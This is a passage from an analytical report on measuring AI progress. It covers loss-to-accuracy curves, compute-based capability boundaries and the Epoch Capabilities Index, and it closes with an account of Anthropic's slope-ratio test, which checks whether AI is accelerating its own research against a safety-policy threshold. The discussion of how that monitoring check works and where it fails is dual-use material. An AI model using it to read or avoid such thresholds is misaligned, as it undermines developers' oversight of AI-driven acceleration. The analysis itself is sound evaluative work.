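Converting loss into accuracy makes sense only if models with the same loss get about the same score. In controlled experiments they usually do. Du and colleagues found that models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on a single curve of score against loss for each benchmark, so models with the same loss scored nearly the same regardless of size.

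In July 2026, Qin and colleagues extended this result to different ways of using data. Some of their models read each document once, some read the same documents repeatedly, and some also read paraphrases. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed one curve when plotted against bits per byte on held-out text. On harder tests, such as programming and math problems, models this small score close to chance, so the team instead measured loss on the answers, which also followed a single curve. Their conclusion that loss predicts capability "independent of training setting" is too broad, because their largest model had only 600 million parameters and all the text came from one corpus or from paraphrases of it.

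*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) makes a more careful claim, based on work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the tokenizer changes. The tokenizer part is hard to reconcile with the comparison of 85 tokenizers described earlier, in which bits per byte barely predicted scores. The models in that comparison may have had such similar losses that other differences between them affected scores more.

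A single curve relating loss to accuracy may not fit models trained on different data. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, both groups had the same HellaSwag accuracy at the same loss. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher, even when their loss was worse. On CoQA, a question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss changed which collection seemed better.

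Lourie and colleagues also sorted 46 benchmarks from an earlier study by how accuracy changed as loss fell. Only 18, or 39 percent, had a smooth, predictable trend. On the rest, accuracy fell, stayed flat, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much, or rose before falling again. This figure probably exaggerates the problem for sigmoids, because a trend counted as predictable only if it was close to a straight line after a simple transformation, which excludes some S-shaped curves. Other failures may come from the setup. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but it did show one in another set with a wider range of losses.

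A small shift in the curve can distort a growth rate. Suppose the developer in the yearly series changes its training data after year 1, and the midpoint for the medium benchmark moves from 1.95 to 2.00. The year-2 model, with the same loss of 1.95, would score 79.8 percent instead of 62.5, and the gain for that year would be 46 points instead of 29.

One possible remedy is to measure the loss on better text. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract concepts from benchmark questions, select related web passages and rewrite them as about 86,000 texts with explanations and worked problems. They then fitted a sigmoid to predict average scores in six areas, such as coding and reasoning, from the loss on these texts. The typical error was about 4 points across models that differed in developer, size and training data.

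They also trained a model on two trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. The curve linking ordinary validation loss to benchmark scores shifted abruptly at the switch, but the curve for the SuperValid loss hardly moved. A growth series needs this stability because developers change their data between releases. However, the SuperValid texts are derived from the benchmarks whose scores the loss is used to predict. Sun and colleagues also measured loss per token with each model's own tokenizer, so comparisons between developers have the problems described earlier.

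### Capability boundaries by training compute

Developers rarely publish losses, but outsiders can often estimate pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used such estimates for about 7,000 models, most with open weights, to study how high a model can score after post-training, given its base model's pretraining compute. Their capability boundary is the score that only 2 percent of models with a given amount of compute exceed. They modeled it as a sigmoid of the logarithm of compute.

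| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 54% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To test whether the boundary moves over time, they fitted it to models from one period and measured what share of models from the next period stayed within it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Newer models exceeded the boundary too often on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

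This test is less strict than it appears. If 96 percent of new models stay within the boundary, 4 percent exceed it, which is twice the intended share. Each new period also lasted only three months. If training methods became 2.7 times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, three months of progress would be equivalent to only 28 percent more compute, which the test could easily miss.

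The team made a longer, more convincing comparison by evaluating 2,400 additional models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The boundaries fitted to the earlier data still lay above the new models' best scores, with exceptions mainly on MATH Level 5. So on most of these benchmarks, the best score available for a given amount of compute seems to have changed little over that period.

Post-training explains much of the difference between benchmarks. Base models already score close to the boundary for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so a curve based on pretraining loss would miss much of the progress on those two benchmarks. Base models with more compute also often scored lower than those with less, while the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently.

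Zhang and colleagues separately estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, it rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Better methods don't account for all of this rise, because models of the same size can be trained with very different amounts of compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, and training it on 15 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10^24. When the team compared newer and older models at the same compute, the MATH boundary had risen mainly at the high end of the compute range.

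Leaked test questions could also raise mathematics scores. To check, the team compared 90 models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with their results on an older test called MATH-500. Models released after the competition did slightly better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

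## The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark measures progress only while models are on the steep part of its curve, which the best models often climb within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer period by combining dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty into one number per model. Epoch AI publishes the index and refits it as new results come in. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not losses, compute figures or release dates, so it can include models whose developers disclose almost nothing about training.

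### How scores become capabilities

The method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

This link function is the S-shaped curve from the previous section, with capability in place of loss. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. As a result, going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

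Rearranging the formula gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = slope × (capability − difficulty).

The left side is the log-odds of the score. In an invented example, two models take two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model A's score | Model B's score | Log-odds for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73% | 95% | 1, 3 |
| Harder | 12% | 27% | −2, −1 |

These four equations have six unknowns, so the scores alone don't determine a unique solution. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The analyst therefore has to choose the scale's zero point and unit.

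Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If we do the same with the easier benchmark, each model's capability equals its log-odds on that benchmark, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. On the harder benchmark, the log-odds rise by only 1 from A to B while capability rises by 2, so the slope is 0.5. The difficulty works out to 5. A third model that took only the harder benchmark and scored 50 percent would therefore have a capability of 5. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

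The published index sets its scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, instead of fixing a benchmark. If A and B were these two models, every capability would be ten times its old value plus 120, and the third model would be at 170. The gap between the third model and B would still equal the gap between B and A.

Percentage growth in the index has no meaning because the zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI also warns that a slope in points per year means nothing by itself, although a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 units on the original scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 of today's points.

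### Fitting real scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces all the scores, so the fit minimizes the squared errors plus a small penalty on large parameter values, called regularization. Without this penalty, any sufficiently high difficulty would fit about equally well for a benchmark on which every model scored zero.

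The penalty also pulls the estimates toward zero. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* questions whether reducing noise justifies biasing the numbers that people want from the index. The bias is probably mild for models with many scores.

The current version is Bayesian. Epoch AI starts with a wide, flat range of possible values for each capability and difficulty, then calculates which combinations are plausible given the benchmark scores. A model's published score is the average of its plausible values, and a 90 percent interval shows the uncertainty. This version no longer pulls capabilities toward zero, but it still pulls extreme slopes toward the others, by an amount estimated from the data. Epoch AI rescales every plausible solution so that the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, keep fixed scores. These two therefore have no uncertainty, and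 any other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

The Bayesian version also accounts for random errors being smaller near 0 and 100 percent. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a typical error of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50 percent. At an expected score of 95 percent, the typical error is 4.4 percentage points. But the curve is so flat there that this error equals about 9 index points, compared with 4 at 50 percent. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, after adjusting for guessing and similar effects.

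The logistic link function is an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, against 86.4 percent for the logistic curve. On the logistic curve, going from 80 to 90 percent takes twice as large an increase in capability as going from 50 to 60, while on the straight line both take the same increase. It isn't possible to tell from the scores which is right. The choice matters more for the gap between two neighboring models than for the overall trend.

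The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. When Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, growth ranged from about 10 to 15 points per year on today's scale, around a central estimate of 13. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

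### Tests on simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration. In one setup, they spread 600 models over 2020 to 2030. Capability grew steadily until 2027 and then two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at its old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and discarded scores below 5 or above 95 percent.

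They then fitted the index to these scores and drew two connected lines through the frontier models, estimating the date of the break from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The method detected a fourfold speedup only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

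The method was much less reliable when there was no acceleration to find. It reported an acceleration in 38 percent of those simulations, and this false alarm rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one in ten of the periods an analyst checks contained a real acceleration, and the method caught every one, only about 23 percent of its alarms would be correct at the 38 percent rate. Ho and colleagues reasonably recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and suggest that better statistical methods could lower the false alarm rate.

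Early detection also has to rely on very few models. The real index gained a new frontier model about every seven weeks between September 2024 and June 2026, so three months would add only about two. The simulations used a single capability to determine the scores, so they couldn't test what happens when new benchmarks measure different skills from old ones.

The team ran the same procedure on real scores from 2023 onward and found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year (from about 8 to 16 points per year on the index's current scale). Growth increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 the team required for a detection.

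### The trend since 2021

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar result over a longer period. It covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 were at the frontier when released. The best-fitting pair of connected lines met on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it.

The 90 percent intervals were 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one. The slope ratio was 1.85, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line beat a single straight line in 90 percent of resampled datasets on one standard measure of fit, and in about 80 percent on a stricter one, though both penalize extra parameters. The analysis didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve, so it is better evidence that growth sped up than that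 it sped up suddenly.

In September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Each line used the models that were the best of their kind at release.

| Analysis | Frontier models used | Slower rate (points per year) | Faster rate (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trend analysis | 17 models, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3, before April 2024 | 15.5, after April 2024 |
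| September 2026 | 10 non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025; 13 reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 6, non-reasoning | 14, reasoning |

The estimate of the slower rate fell mainly because the September analysis starts later. In the scores behind the first analysis, the frontier rose from 109.0 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points per year, which is close to the recent rate. Over the next 13 months, to GPT-4 Turbo, it rose by only 1.5 points. The first analysis's figure of 8.3 averages these two periods, while the September analysis starts with GPT-4 and so leaves out the fast one. The early scores are very uncertain (the interval for GLaM is 89 to 116), so they can't show that the 2024 acceleration was merely a return to an earlier pace. But the estimated size of the acceleration does depend on the starting date.

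The faster rate fell partly because separate lines allow for a jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals almost nine months of progress at the slower rate. Connected lines don't allow for a jump, so this gain appeared as faster growth in the first analysis.

Changes to the data also mattered. The first analysis gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and dated it to May 2024. The September data separate the May version, which scored 127.2, from the September version, which scored 132.7. Giving the May model the higher score probably made the break look earlier than it was.

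The frontier grew steadily within the reasoning period, gaining 14.8 points per year from o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). No model released in the next two months beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, and by mid-August the trend line was two points above that score.

The record then rose quickly. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later that month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard for an employee.

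The September trend line, extended to the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, gives a score of about 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the upper edge of that range. But GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between the two reports, probably because of new results and refitting. If refitting raised Fable 5.2's score by the same amount, that increase accounts for about half of the excess over the trend.

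Comparing scores from different editions of the index can therefore distort a growth rate. The rate from Claude Fable 5 in the September data to Fable 5.2 in the November data is about 27 points per year. If refitting accounts for three points of the difference between the two scores, the rate is 20 points per year. An analyst should take both scores from the same edition.

### Growth between neighboring releases

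Growth between consecutive frontier models varies widely, even within one edition. The scores and 90 percent intervals below come from data Epoch AI published in September 2026. The last column gives a rough 90 percent range for the growth rate, assuming that the errors of neighboring scores are independent and approximately normal.

| Model | Release date | Score | Published interval | Growth since previous model (points per year) | Rough range for growth |
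|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97 to 138.02 | – | – |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92 to 143.72 | 23 | 12 to 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62 to 147.29 | 7 | −3 to 16 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34 to 148.51 | 55 | −9 to 120 |

For example, o1 scored 6.03 points more than o1-mini and came out 96 days later, so growth was 6.03 × 365/96, or 23 points per year. The fitted rate of 14 points per year falls within all three ranges, so the table is consistent with constant growth, even though the three rates by themselves suggest fast progress, then a sharp slowdown, then very fast progress.

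The rate of 55 points per year is so high because o3 gained only 2.43 points but came out just 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing by such a short gap magnifies errors, as it does with losses. The first trend analysis instead dated this version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April, which would shorten the gap to seven days and raise the rate to 127 points per year.

With intervals this wide, two models would have to be about a year apart for the rough range for the rate of improvement between them to narrow to ±3 points per year. The true error may be smaller, because neighboring models are often tested on the same benchmarks and some of their errors cancel.

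### Whether the benchmarks caused the 2024 break

The index could start rising faster even if the pace of progress stayed the same, because newer benchmarks might test skills in which models were already improving faster. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this may have happened in 2024. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, tasks that suited these models.

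For example, suppose models improve by a constant 5 points per year in factual knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index with 80 percent of its weight on knowledge and 20 percent on reasoning grows by 7 points per year. If the benchmarks change and the weights reverse, it grows by 13. The index's growth rate nearly doubles, about as much as in the first trend analysis, although models improve no faster at either skill.

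The essay's evidence is that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have fitted slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, or about twice as steep without regularization. Steeper slopes wouldn't by themselves inflate the index, because the fit accounts for each benchmark's slope. This correction works if every benchmark follows the same logistic curve and measures the same underlying capability. But if newer benchmarks measure something different, a fit that gives each model a single capability value could produce both steeper slopes and higher scores for recent models.

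According to the essay, this evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models better, which the fit would correctly account for. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because much of the data comes from recent models, which score near the top of them. Splitting the benchmarks at 2024 was also arbitrary, and the author had to look up some of the release dates.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model up to then, scored 135.2. The two came out six days apart, which suggests that the reasoning models' lead, at least, isn't just an effect of benchmarks changing over time. Benchmarks that favor reasoning could still exaggerate the gap.

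Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers were tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. They fitted the index separately to recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported and to recent benchmarks that those developers hadn't reported. Capabilities were about 3 points higher on the reported benchmarks, on the index's current scale, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance. This is mildly reassuring about tuning, though it doesn't test whether the benchmarks as a whole had shifted toward reasoning.

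The most useful cross-checks come from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the subject of a later section), a mathematics index and a WeirdML index. Progress had accelerated on the first three. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a jump between them and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The broad result held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. However, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the precise growth rate remained uncertain.

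WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's restrictions may explain this, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break in the trend.

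The essay argues that the same results support its objection. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, is a single benchmark, so its makeup didn't change in 2024, and it has no break. The mathematics index combines several benchmarks. The only one from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has a slope 30 to 40 percent lower than the others, and the mathematics index appears to have a smaller break than the main index. This pattern fits the objection, but four measures are too few to establish it.

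Both explanations may be partly right. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models more easily. The evidence that progress sped up is fairly strong in those areas but much weaker for capabilities in general, where the only measure without a break also has the least data from before 2024. Running a fixed set of old and new benchmarks on models from both periods would help separate the two explanations.

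### More than one dimension

A single capability score can't show how models' strengths differ. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

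They also describe how Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the main patterns in nearly the same data. Two patterns explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. One was close to the index. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because models with a high value were strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields, on the same scale as the general one. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. GPT-6 Astra therefore scores 2 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the general index but 3 points lower in software engineering. When the lead passes from one developer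 to another, the difference in the general index reflects a change in the mix of skills as well as progress.

A four-axis version of the index, from the summer of 2026, gives each model four capability scores instead of one. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicts scores left out of the fit considerably better than a single axis does. But only about 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until the statistical model included extra assumptions.

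One of those assumptions is that each release in a model family is probably better than the one before, and by more when the gap between them is longer. This makes the estimates more stable for models with few scores, but it also builds some growth over time into the results, which the single-axis index avoids by ignoring dates. The frontier seems to be accelerating with the latest releases on the axis for long practical tasks. Recent growth on the axis for older tests can't be estimated reliably, because the benchmarks that define that axis have no results for current frontier models.

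## Anthropic's slope-ratio test for acceleration

Anthropic keeps a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and uses it to check whether its own models are improving faster than before. The slope ratio is the growth rate after a chosen date divided by the growth rate before it, so a ratio of 2 means progress is twice as fast. Anthropic introduced the test in April 2026 with a result between 1.86 and 4.3, and then argued that AI hadn't caused the speed-up. The cause matters because the company's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration driven by AI.

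### Thresholds on the pace of progress

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. One of its thresholds concerns automated research. The current wording is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published about its new models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, meaning within a factor of five. They also cross it if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress "for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D".

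That wording doesn't quantify the acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the test, gives the example of a doubling, or roughly two years of progress in one. Anthropic counts only the part of the acceleration that AI causes. A larger staff or more computing power could also speed up progress, but neither would indicate the feedback loop that the threshold is meant to detect early.

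OpenAI has a comparable threshold. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "critical" level for self-improvement by causing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI requires a larger speed-up than Anthropic, but it measures from a fixed year, so gradual increases since 2024 add up, whereas Anthropic compares the latest models with a trend that includes fairly recent ones.

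Anthropic uses the slope ratio as a first check. It reasons that if capabilities in general aren't accelerating, AI can't be accelerating them, and that if they are, the cause still has to be found. The first inference fails if AI is offsetting a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from 14 to 7 index points per year without AI, because good ideas were getting harder to find, and AI doubled it back to 14. The slope ratio would be 1. Something like this may be happening, since Anthropic believes that internal use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress. A ratio near 1 is evidence that the pace hasn't doubled, but AI could still be responsible for much of that pace.

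### How Anthropic calculates the ratio

The private index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), uses the same logistic model as Epoch AI's index but different data. In April 2026 it covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the internal and external results, so the two sets are weakly linked, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ones. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers or tell whether its models do unusually well on its own benchmarks.

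Anthropic calculates the trend from only its own frontier models. It scores each model at several settings, for example with and without written reasoning, and takes the highest result. This slightly favors models with many settings, because each setting is another chance at a lucky score. Anthropic then fits a line with one bend to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It fixes the bend at each of the three models before the latest release in turn, which gives three ratios, whereas Ho and colleagues let the data determine the date of the bend.

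The company also ran several checks. It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and used the spread of the results as a 95 percent interval for each score. It tried leaving out whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. Finally, it refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. That could easily happen because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the newest model well.

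Anthropic gives no figures from the last two checks, and its descriptions of the results are hard to reconcile. It reports in one place that leaving out benchmarks and models confirmed the "relative stability" of the slope ratio, but in another that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method. It identifies the selection of benchmarks as the largest source of uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

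The published intervals probably understate that uncertainty. Suppose an index is a plain average over n benchmarks, whose results vary independently with variance v. If the benchmarks are a sample of all those Anthropic could have used, the average has a sampling variance of v/n. But an average over a random 80 percent of them differs from the full average with a variance of only

v/n × (1/0.8 − 1) = v/(4n).

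The spread of the refits is therefore half the true standard error, and the usual correction is to double the width of the interval. The factor of two is approximate because AECI isn't a plain average. Some of the error also cancels when two models are tested on the same benchmarks.

### How one model sets the ratio

The lowest and highest ratios in April came from the following slopes, in AECI points per year.

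| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio | Frontier models after the breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | Mythos Preview |

Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on a single new model. A slope of 67.4 points per year amounts to a jump of 11.3 points in 61 days, compared with 2.6 at the old slope. Moving the breakpoint back to Opus 4.5, in November 2025, spreads the jump over 134 days and includes another model from before the jump in the later slope, which cuts the ratio by more than half.

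These ratios can be roughly reconstructed from the next system card, published nine days later for Opus 4.7. In it, Anthropic fitted a single line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points per year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line and the later slope starts from the line at the breakpoint, the ratio is 3.6 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 and 1.9 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. If Mythos Preview had also been on the line, both ratios would be 1.

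When only one model comes after the breakpoint, the arithmetic reduces to

ratio = 1 + excess / (old slope × time since the breakpoint),

where the excess is the number of points by which the new model beats the old trend. The time in the denominator has a large effect. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.8 instead of 3.6.

The uncertainty in the score matters about as much. In a June refit, the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95 percent interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Over that interval, the reconstructed ratio ranges from 2.4 to 5.3. Doubling the interval's width extends the range to about 1.2 to 7. Mythos Preview was probably above the trend, but these data can't distinguish a modest speed-up from a very large one. In simulations, a similar procedure by Ho and colleagues often falsely detected acceleration, even though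 its later line was usually fitted to more models.

### The dispute over what caused the bend

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. The most direct evidence came from interviews, in which the people behind the advances it could identify said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic told external reviewers more about these advances but kept the details from the public because the research is sensitive, so the public has to take this evidence largely on trust.

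Outside commentators have mostly proposed another cause that doesn't involve AI research assistants. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the excess to Mythos Preview's larger size, because Opus 4.7 came out days later and was almost exactly on the old line. Size and new research could both have contributed. If size was the main cause, the jump would not by itself make later progress faster, but another increase in size could cause another jump.

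Anthropic also points out that the ratio measures past progress, while the threshold concerns a model's future effect. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend can't show what Mythos Preview itself will do for research. That is correct, but it also means a low ratio could not have ruled out that the model meets the threshold. Opus 4.7's position on the old line is weak evidence too, because Anthropic's staff had only had Mythos Preview since 24 February, about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, which left little time for it to affect that model's development.

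#### The fourfold productivity gain

The most disputed number comes from a survey in which Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4. The company argues that research progress rises by much less than individual productivity, partly because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimates that a fourfold productivity gain less than doubles the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take a gain of about 40-fold.

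Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75, which is much closer to the threshold. If progress rises as a power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Greenblatt's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.40, so a 5.6-fold gain would double the pace. With Anthropic's exponent, doubling the pace would require a gain seven times as large. Anthropic doesn't explain in the card how it arrived at its exponent.

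The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, suspected that staff had overestimated their gains, and Cunningham and colleagues reached the same view. Anthropic reprinted METR's findings in September. According to the Opus 4.7 card, the survey was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic cautioned that quick reactions to such a question wouldn't be reliable. However, respondents chose from fixed options after seeing an example with a 1.25-fold gain, which may have lowered their answers. If the true gain was twofold, progress would be 1.1 times as fast with Anthropic's exponent and 1.3 times as fast with Greenblatt's.

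The survey also used a different baseline from the slope ratio. Staff compared themselves with people who had no AI, but they had already been using earlier Claude models during the period covered by the old trend. Only the additional gain since then could have made the trend steeper.

#### Research contributions by the model

In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims creates a selection effect, since it would have missed any contribution that nobody had noticed.

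An external test provides some evidence that the model could contribute ideas. The testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to come up with, implement and test those four insights. But unlike much AI research, the problem was well defined and gave fast, clear feedback. The testers also found that the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

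Anthropic relied mainly on staff experience, not on the index, when it decided that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold. In daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic was less confident in this decision than in the same decision for any earlier model.

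### Later system cards

Anthropic has continued to publish AECI results, but in the cards from June to September 2026 it compared each model with the trend line from before Mythos Preview and gave no new slope ratio.

| Model | Date (2026) | AECI score (95 percent interval) | Position relative to the old trend | Treatment in the slope-ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8), in the June refit | 5.8 points above | Ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 |
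| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | – | 1.0 point above | Not a frontier model, ratios unchanged |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | – | On the line | Not a frontier model, ratios unchanged |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview | New frontier model, no ratio given |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Above | Not counted as a frontier model, ratios unchanged |
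| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | Above, by a similar margin | No ratio given |

#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

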